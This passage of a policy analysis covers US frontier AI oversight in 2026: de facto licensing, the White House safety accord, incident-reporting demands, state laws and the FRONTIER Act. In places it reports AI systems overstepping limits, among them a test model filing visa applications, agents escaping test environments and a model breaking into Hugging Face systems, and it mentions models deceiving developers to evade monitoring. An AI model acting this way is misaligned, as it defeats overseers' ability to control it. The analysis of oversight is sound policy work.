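No American law or regulation sets up a licensing system for AI models, and Order 14409 disclaims one. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps taken since June amount to licensing anyway, because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) again discussed this "de facto" system, along with what outsiders did not know about it. One question was whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, which would matter to Britain and its AISI.

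People with quite different politics agree with Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued on June 26 that the voluntary programme was an involuntary system of preapproval, and that events had proved it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, considers GPT-5.6 the deciding case, because after June 12 the administration might only have been singling out Anthropic, but it then did something similar to OpenAI.

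The legal basis of each step bears on the argument, because the government's formal power was very uneven.

| Step | Legal authority | If the company refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Defense Production Act | It would break federal law | Federal Register |
| Offer of a 30-day review, June 2 | The president's general powers; no particular statute | No penalty | White House |
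| Directive to Anthropic, June 12 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations, read in a new way | It would risk export-control penalties | Mayer Brown |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None made public | No formal penalty, but perhaps a directive like Anthropic's | Center for American Progress |
| Framework, July 31 | A draft order that the government withholds | No penalty known | Bot Mutiny |

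Only one of the four steps in 2026 was legally binding, so the licensing claim depends on how much the threat of that step affected the other three. The claim holds up well for June and early July. Anthropic needed a licence, and OpenAI wanted to launch but, at the government's request, waited until officials agreed. The emails about trusted partners, which Conner did not have when the think tank published its case, show that officials were also approving customers. They begin the day before GPT-5.6's limited release, five weeks before the framework existed. The government's own index describes the partners as "cleared" and their names as coming from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

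The evidence for the months since is thinner. The emails show that officials were still clearing partners in September, but not that they turned anyone down or held back another public launch. The best test of whether the scheme is voluntary would be a company that declined a review and released its model without trouble, but the public cannot tell whether this has happened because it does not know which companies take part. Even without threats, companies face some pressure to join because, as Fenwick notes, the federal government is a large customer of many of them.

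The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the export-control directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration can also point out that it lifted the controls within three weeks and cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two, which a government set on controlling every release would be unlikely to do. But a system that approves releases quickly can still be a licensing system, and the speed of these two decisions is weak evidence about the next one.

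### Open to abuse, or merely unprepared

Some critics think the system is unlawful or invites abuse. An article in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that a president who tried to create a permit system without a statute would quickly lose in court. The June 12 directive avoided that problem by invoking a statute, even if its reading of the statute was strained. An informal request, like the one to OpenAI, is harder to challenge than a formal rule because it leaves a court with little to strike down.

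The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about the leverage this creates. If a company needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue, the government can ask for concessions, at first for good purposes and later perhaps over what a model may say. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. No evidence has emerged that anything like this has happened. But the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Since February, the Defense Department had been fighting to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use its models. When the same government then singles out that company's products, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is security or a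 grudge, because the rules are secret and they have no standard to judge the decision by.

Other critics see improvisation more than malice. The Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable ban "chaotic", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. The record supports them, since Commerce acted seven weeks before the framework was ready, did not consult other agencies, and sent a letter that its recipient could not comply with as written. Theresa Payton, the White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell in August that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

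The order has weaknesses even as written. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It also objects that there are no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a voluntary review has gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government that collects sensitive details of every leading model becomes a target for hackers.

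Some of these critics want the government to do more. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has roughly the structure a working system would need, but wrongly leaves participation optional. Supporting compulsory review is compatible with fearing abuse, because a law that required review would also have to state who decides, by when and on what grounds, and the present arrangement lacks those limits.

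### The case for a presidential power

If the warning about Fable was accurate, anyone with an account and the right trick could have used one of the world's best hacking tools, and each day of delay gave attackers more time. Congress could not have passed a law in time, and a voluntary framework would have depended on the company agreeing that its own safeguards had failed. In that situation, someone in government needs the authority to act within hours.

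The Center for American Progress had argued before 2026 that the executive branch might need to act against a dangerous model. Conner accepts that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Even while its models were switched off, Anthropic said it supported a government power to stop dangerous releases, provided that a law set out a fair and open procedure based on technical facts, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

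So the argument is more about the power's limits than about whether it should exist. Conner would have Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The June 12 directive proved temporary only because Commerce chose to withdraw it. The government did not publish it at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and it had no publicly known expiry date.

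The Commerce Department could fix part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department identify the technical abilities that worry it and publish a control in a category that export law reserves for newly restricted items. Every developer would then know in advance what triggers a licence requirement, and no company could suspect that the rule existed only for it. A court or Congress would still have to decide whether export law covers the remote use of a model.

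## What has the White House demanded since September 2026?

Over the summer of 2026 the administration dealt with one model at a time. Since the end of September it has also made demands about how AI companies run themselves. It wants them to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and tell the government when a model misbehaves. Congress has not passed a law requiring any of this.

### The accord of September 29

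President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and Trump told federal agencies to use the term in an executive order that day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The White House did not ask any European company to sign.

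The text fills one page, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
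2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers more than the pre-release review of hacking ability that Trump set up in June. But every report under it goes to the company's own board, and none has to go to the government or the public. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose outside testing of its models instead of a full audit.

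Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Legally, it is a voluntary pledge with no penalties or dates. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

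Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has done so against companies that broke their privacy promises. A signatory that advertised its four layers and never built them might face a similar case. But the accord is so general that almost any control, even a bad one, would satisfy it.

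### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force has no budget or statutory authority, as Stan points out, so its leaders can issue binding orders only through the agencies they already run.

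The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day window, which closes on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*, describes how the members divided the work:

- The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".
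- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.
- Michael will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems.

By the White House's own account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The administration is divided over how much oversight it wants. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary pre-release reviews, which had extended to Google's top models by October. Michael, who is building the reporting system, and the Trump adviser David Sacks worry more that regulation will slow development or reduce competition. The system need not slow anyone down, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to want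 early warning of hacks, but Michael seems unlikely to make it more demanding than he has to.

### "Not optional"

The Force made its first demand on October 9, before it had formally met. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had filed visa applications with the State Department, the Force's leaders issued a statement telling all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

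The leaders did not define an incident, so a company trying to comply would first have to work out what counts as one. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" includes every time a customer uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. The Anthropic case suggests that the threshold for reporting is low, since the State Department processed none of the applications and nobody had broken into its systems. The case does not settle whether a company must report a near miss that never left its own test environment. Users also constantly try to jailbreak public models, and a report on each attempt would overwhelm the officials who had to read them. Without a shared threshold, each company has to choose its own, and the company that reports most conscientiously may look the most dangerous because it discloses more incidents.

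"Immediately" is just as hard to apply. The time could run from the event, its discovery, or the moment the company understands what happened. Anthropic's model filed one application in May and 19 in August. The company discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the government on October 8 and 9, about five months after the first event but within three weeks of finding out. The Force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but they did not say whether this had been a delay. California usually allows 15 days, so a report that meets its deadline could still be too late for the White House.

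The leaders also did not name an office that should receive the reports, and Michael's reporting system did not yet exist. Anthropic had told the State Department and the Force. The leaders wanted the company to inform everyone affected and the public too, and they expected all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

Reporting to the Force also carries a risk for the company. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. A company that admits a problem to the Force is therefore also telling Ferguson, whose agency may want to use the admission against it. Kolt and colleagues proposed some legal protection for honest reports to address this kind of fear, but the October 9 statement offers none.

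The legal authority for the demand is weak. The leaders cited no statute, whereas Biden's reporting order was based on one, and calling the duty a "critical national security obligation" does not make it law. They referred to "a memorandum of understanding" with the frontier labs, apparently meaning the accord. But under the accord, companies report problems to their boards, and they never promised to report incidents to the government. The demand also covers all AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, which had declined to sign the accord ten days earlier.

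As Curi and colleagues note, the leaders did not explain how they would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The government could still punish a company by sending another export-control letter from the Commerce Department, opening an FTC case, or buying from someone else. Large developers probably worry more about these measures than about California's fines. But relying on them is a poor way to run a reporting system, because a company cannot tell which lapses would bring a penalty and has no rule to cite if it thinks the penalty is unfair.

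In the Force's defence, it responded within a day or so of learning about the visa applications. If officials had stopped to draft definitions first, they would have had no demand in place for the next incident, though that excuse gets weaker the longer the definitions take.

### The December deadlines

On December 3, the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement.

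| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

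The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, receive the first report two years later and still have met every deadline.

The order of the dates is also odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. These are "minimum internal standards", so unless the Force sets a common minimum, each auditor may end up measuring a company against rules the company wrote for itself. The commitment on the board is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Only the roadmap has to be announced, and the list does not require anyone to publish an audit.

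Nothing in the table concerns incident reporting, eight weeks after the Force called it "not optional". The December meeting touched on a related problem when officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Such a discovery may matter far more than a false visa application, but it is not clearly an incident, because the model may have done what its researchers asked.

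The dates make the accord easier to check. Until December, a company could say it was still working on its commitments. From January 1, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, but they are unlikely to learn much about what the auditors have found before the Force's 120 days end on February 12.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would soon be obsolete and have unintended consequences, which is the administration's main argument against legislation. This is a reasonable concern about detailed technical rules, as the trouble with compute thresholds shows. The argument is weaker against turning the accord itself into law, because its four layers are so general that they would not go out of date any faster in a statute than in a pledge.

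Trump gave reporters a different reason, saying "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Outsiders do find it hard, but the government's own testers at CAISI already examine frontier models, and the accord asks every signatory to bring in an outsider.

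Kupor and other officials also believe that audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law, which could make them as effective as ordinary government oversight. They have a point, because once an auditor has told a board committee that a control does not work, directors who assure investors that it does risk a lawsuit. But securities law protects investors, and a company can often satisfy it by giving a warning. Basu reports that Anthropic, in the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning may one day help the company in court without making any model safer. Sacks has also argued that the law would punish companies that neglect safety, and safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

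Several signatories of the accord don't think it is enough. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, thought the government was listening to people's concerns without giving up its view that regulation inhibits innovation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because he thinks the race between developers drives them to unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. Voluntary controls are weakest against this competitive pressure, because a company that delays a model to fix a problem can fall behind one that doesn't.

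Clayton may let the industry go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and knows the model from finance. The brokerage industry's own body, FINRA, largely regulates American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the commission supervises it. Unless Congress acts, an AI version would have no such backing, so Microsoft and Amazon could stay out of it as they stayed out of the accord.

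## Which reporting duties are binding US law, and what would Congress change?

For now, the binding reporting duties in the United States come from state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and a company that ignores its reporting requirements risks a fine. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its main requirements from the same day. The White House demanded incident reports in October, but a company that ignores the demand breaks no statute. Members of Congress have proposed a federal system to replace the state laws, most fully in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

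### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places more duties on a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

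Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A smaller developer only has to include basic product information, such as the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, so it can comply without addressing whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

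Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it addresses that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. It also has to cover the models the company uses internally. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use cover "any assessment" the company has made, according to the rule quoted on *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A company that makes few assessments will therefore have little to summarise.

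Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Many small frauds would not qualify, whatever their total cost, unless they formed a single incident.

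The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. Kodama and Chen summarise California's version. The full wording appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same four categories:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
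- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories apply only when harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Only the deception category could give officials early warning, and the developer first judges whether its model's behaviour was serious enough to qualify.

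A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send the office confidential reports.

The clause that sets the $1 million maximum fine applies only to large developers. A smaller company with a model above the threshold has the same duty to report an incident but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

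SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on each complaint. Other staff in California rely on general labour law, which, as Kodama and Chen explain, covers reports of legal violations, so an engineer outside the safety team has weaker protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

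Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the regime foundational but limited, and questioned whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

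### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act is similar enough to California's SB 53 that Kodama and Chen do not discuss it separately. The two main differences they note are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and requires more detailed safety frameworks.

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the text that passed the Illinois Senate, large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, and must have a published framework and start the annual audits from January 1, 2028. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed statements.

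The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may require them to read on its premises and forbid notes. They then report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework rules. Because the developer writes the framework, the audit can show that the developer follows its commitments but not that they are adequate. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the copy the developer must send to state officials is also redacted.

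Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive reports and license assessors. It would divide developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below.

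| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Published safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration and regular summaries of internal risk |
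| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The spending test brings in companies that the state laws treat as small. A startup that raised billions from investors and sold $20 million of services a year would be a large developer under the bill but far below California's revenue threshold. A company with no revenue would stay in the bottom tier, however much it spent. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework, and it would publish its first transparency report only when it made a model available to others.

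The bill's biggest change to incident reporting would be to remove the requirement of death or injury from two of California's four categories. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to its model weights and any loss of control of a model within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had happened. The deception category would stay almost the same. If there was an imminent risk to life, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

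The bill does not define "loss of control". On a natural reading, it includes a model that escapes from its test environment, even if nobody is hurt. The sponsors had a recent case in mind. In the same week, the public learned that a model had broken out of its developer's test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," said Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But companies will disagree about milder cases, such as a model that briefly uses a tool it was told not to use, so the Under Secretary would need to specify which cases count.

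Companies would also risk much larger fines by staying silent. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation, and the fine applies to every frontier developer. A company that hid an incident for a year, with the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, would face an expected fine of up to $36.5 million, compared with at most $100,000 in California. Courts might never impose the maximum, but a fine on that scale could exceed the cost of bad publicity.

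### Audits, assessments and the register

The bill would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising very little, which is one of the main weaknesses of the state laws. An annual audit would check whether large developers follow their frameworks, in terms that repeat much of the Illinois law. Unlike officials in Illinois, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of what the company publishes.

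For very large developers, probably about five companies, the bill adds a check on whether their safety measures are good enough. Each would hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the assessors would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If the assessors concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, they would have to file an extra report within seven days.

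These assessments must find that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 10% chance that it causes a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Many people would object to that result, especially since the company would collect much of the benefit while the public bore most of the risk. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, and an assessor paid by the company may favor a high estimate of the benefits.

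The bill is meant to limit that pressure. An assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It would lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But victims of a disaster could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some immunity may be necessary, because few firms would do this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the limit on lawsuits would leave the Under Secretary as almost the only check on careless assessors.

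The bill also doesn't fine a company for rejecting an assessor's recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

The public register would list every large developer that had filed a disclosure statement. The statement would name the company's owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 5% if the company is privately held. A company would need a current statement to develop or operate a frontier model, but this is not licensing, because nothing in the bill lets the Under Secretary reject a company that files its paperwork and pays the fee.

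### Orders to suspend a model

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
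2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

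A company that disobeys could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

This would be a clear improvement on the June 12 directive against Anthropic's models. Every order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The protections would be weakest at the start. The hearing would take place before the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints, and the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, not provisional ones. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep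 a model switched off for up to 45 days without an ordinary court challenge, compared with the 18 days that the June controls lasted.

The power may also be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the catastrophe itself need not be imminent. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon next year arguably presents that risk today.

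In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that bypassed it. This would prevent another directive like the one Commerce issued in June only if the government cited such a risk as its reason. Commerce based the June directive partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models, and it could argue that export controls issued for that reason fall outside the bill.

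### What the bill leaves out

The bill would require an incident report to include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary would have to review every report and could require more information by regulation, but could not subpoena records or question witnesses the way an accident investigator can. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could partly make up for this by ordering a new assessment after an incident and reading the supporting material. Smaller developers would face no similar follow-up. The bill also wouldn't require the Under Secretary to pass a worrying report on to the Secretary, the only official who could stop a model. Only licensed assessors would have to alert the Secretary, within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

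Employees could use the bill's confidential reporting system, which is open to the public, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it. This may be the most damaging omission, because the government would have no power to investigate and would depend heavily on insiders to learn what companies had left out of their reports. California's protections for employees would probably survive, since the bill displaces state rules on what developers disclose and not on how they treat staff who speak up, but those protections would not help an employee in Texas.

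The bill provides no money for the new office beyond fees that cover the cost of the register. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary. The Secretary would fill the position without the Senate confirmation that every other under secretary in the department needs. The new under secretary would have 180 days to find staff, write three sets of rules and build two reporting systems. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, which already employs people who test frontier models.

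The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If more efficient methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the office could not cover those models without a new act of Congress.

Congress could close most of these gaps with short amendments, and the bill is still at an early stage. Its last recorded action was a referral to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

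### The earlier draft and the rival bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and that also covered cybersecurity, research and the workforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later the sponsors had made the core of the draft stricter by cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, adding the spending test and giving the Secretary the power to suspend models.

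They also dropped provisions the new system would need. The draft had protected whistleblowers across the industry, authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though he also wanted some flaws fixed. His praise is fair for the bill's duties, but a strict reporting law could achieve less than a weaker one with a budget if there are no staff to read the reports.

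Two other proposals overlap with parts of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Moran's proposal concerns incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act concerns shutting models down. The FRONTIER Act links the two, so that a developer's or assessor's report can lead to an order. Neither of these other proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

The most divisive part of the bill is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

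It is unclear whether "new" here means only duties that states create after the bill passes or any state duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The sponsors intend the clause to reach existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. If Congress leaves the wording as it is, a court will probably have to decide.

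The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard instead of what Representative Scott Peters calls "a fifty-state patchwork". Companies train and sell their models nationally, they say, and a developer dealing with an emergency shouldn't have to work out which states need a report, in what form and by when. Levi and colleagues also describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The federal duties would mostly be stricter than the state duties they replace, giving safety advocates something in exchange. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

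So far, though, state frontier AI safety laws differ little. Illinois's law follows the same core template as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent. If the other states did the same, companies could follow a single set of rules without Congress displacing any state's law. But the bill would leave the less uniform state laws in place, including California's training-data law, AB 2013, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

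Most of the ideas have also come from states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* records that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes California as filling a gap while the federal debate stalled. New York then shortened the reporting deadline, Illinois added audits, and the FRONTIER Act contains both. If Congress had preempted state law in 2025 with a copy of SB 53, neither state could have made its change. For big developers, the FRONTIER Act's audits largely address the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 leaves compliance unchecked, but nobody knows which weakness will be found next.

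The argument therefore depends on how well the federal rules would keep up. The Under Secretary would have to review the framework requirements every year, faster than most legislatures work, but could not widen the definition of an incident or lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would block fewer state laws than the June draft, but it has no end date, while the draft's block would have lasted only three years. An expiry date would give Congress a reason to revisit the subject and still give companies several years under a single standard.

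One problem, even for people who want a single national law, is that the bill doesn't make preemption of state laws depend on the federal duties surviving. If a court struck down the publication requirements under the First Amendment, the ban on state laws could remain in force with fewer federal requirements to replace them.

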